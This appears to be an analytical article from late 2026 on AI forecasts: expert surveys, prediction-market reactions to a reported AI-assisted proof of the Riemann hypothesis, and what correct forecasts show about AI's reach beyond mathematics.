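Most forecasts of general AI are not yet due. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The survey a year earlier had put the 50 percent date at 2060.

The Forecasting Research Institute has found that the median expert on its panel underestimates AI progress. This is a good reason to make the panel's dates earlier, but not to replace them with a company's. Experts can underestimate how fast AI's test scores will rise and still be right that it is a long way from producing new theories.

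Metaculus users have generally predicted that the first general AI system will arrive in the 2030s, but their definition has little to do with making discoveries like Einstein's. Among other things, the system must pass a two-hour conversation test and be able to assemble a model Ferrari from instructions. A system could meet every condition without producing a new idea in physics, and one that derived general relativity from old papers might still fail the assembly requirement.

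### Revisions after the Riemann proof

The largest reported revision since 20 November concerns P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed that the chance of an answer before 2028 had risen on prediction markets from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in about a week. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5 percent was too low. He also thinks the 16 percent chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026 is too high, and the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low.

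Anyone who now puts the chance of an early answer to P versus NP above 50 percent must think that at least one of two earlier forecasts was wrong. The market gave an early answer a 5 percent chance, and the superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved in 2026. If both figures were right, the chance of both events was at most 5 percent. Once another problem had been solved, the chance of an early answer to P versus NP could therefore rise from 5 percent to at most 0.05/0.10, or 50 percent. It would reach that limit only if an early answer never came without another solution in 2026.

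### What a correct forecast proves

A correct forecast deserves more credit if the event seemed unlikely when the forecast was made. Altman took little risk in predicting "novel insights" a month after AlphaEvolve. Tao took a greater risk in 2023, when he was working with GPT-4. He wrote that he expected "2026-level AI, when used properly" to be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research", as quoted in AI Beat's *The 2026 prediction* (2026). In September 2024, he still compared the best model to "a mediocre graduate student". His forecast has held up well, provided that using AI properly includes checking its work for mistakes such as the invented theorem in the First Proof test.

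Company heads profit when people believe their forecasts, which gives them the strongest motive to exaggerate but does not make the forecasts wrong. They often have the best information, because they see unreleased models months before anyone else. Disinterested forecasters' predictions for the Riemann hypothesis were about nine years too late. It makes more sense to check each result independently, as the Lean community did for Alpöge's proof, than to believe or dismiss a forecast because of who made it.

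Even if the predicted date was correct under one interpretation of the claim, that does not confirm the other interpretations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best agents score below 20 percent on tasks that involve replicating whole scientific papers. Newer agents may do better, but the proofs from the autumn do not show whether they do.

Some people had nevertheless treated the Riemann hypothesis as a test of AI in general. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, Andrew Sutherland, who later helped verify the proof, said that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Understanding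 AI also considers the possibility that this ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

If Yudkowsky is right, the proof is a warning about expert work and open problems. His argument does not cover new theories, which have no such test. Sutherland's remark is harder to apply, because he was talking about an AI that could prove the hypothesis, and Alpöge steered Claude.
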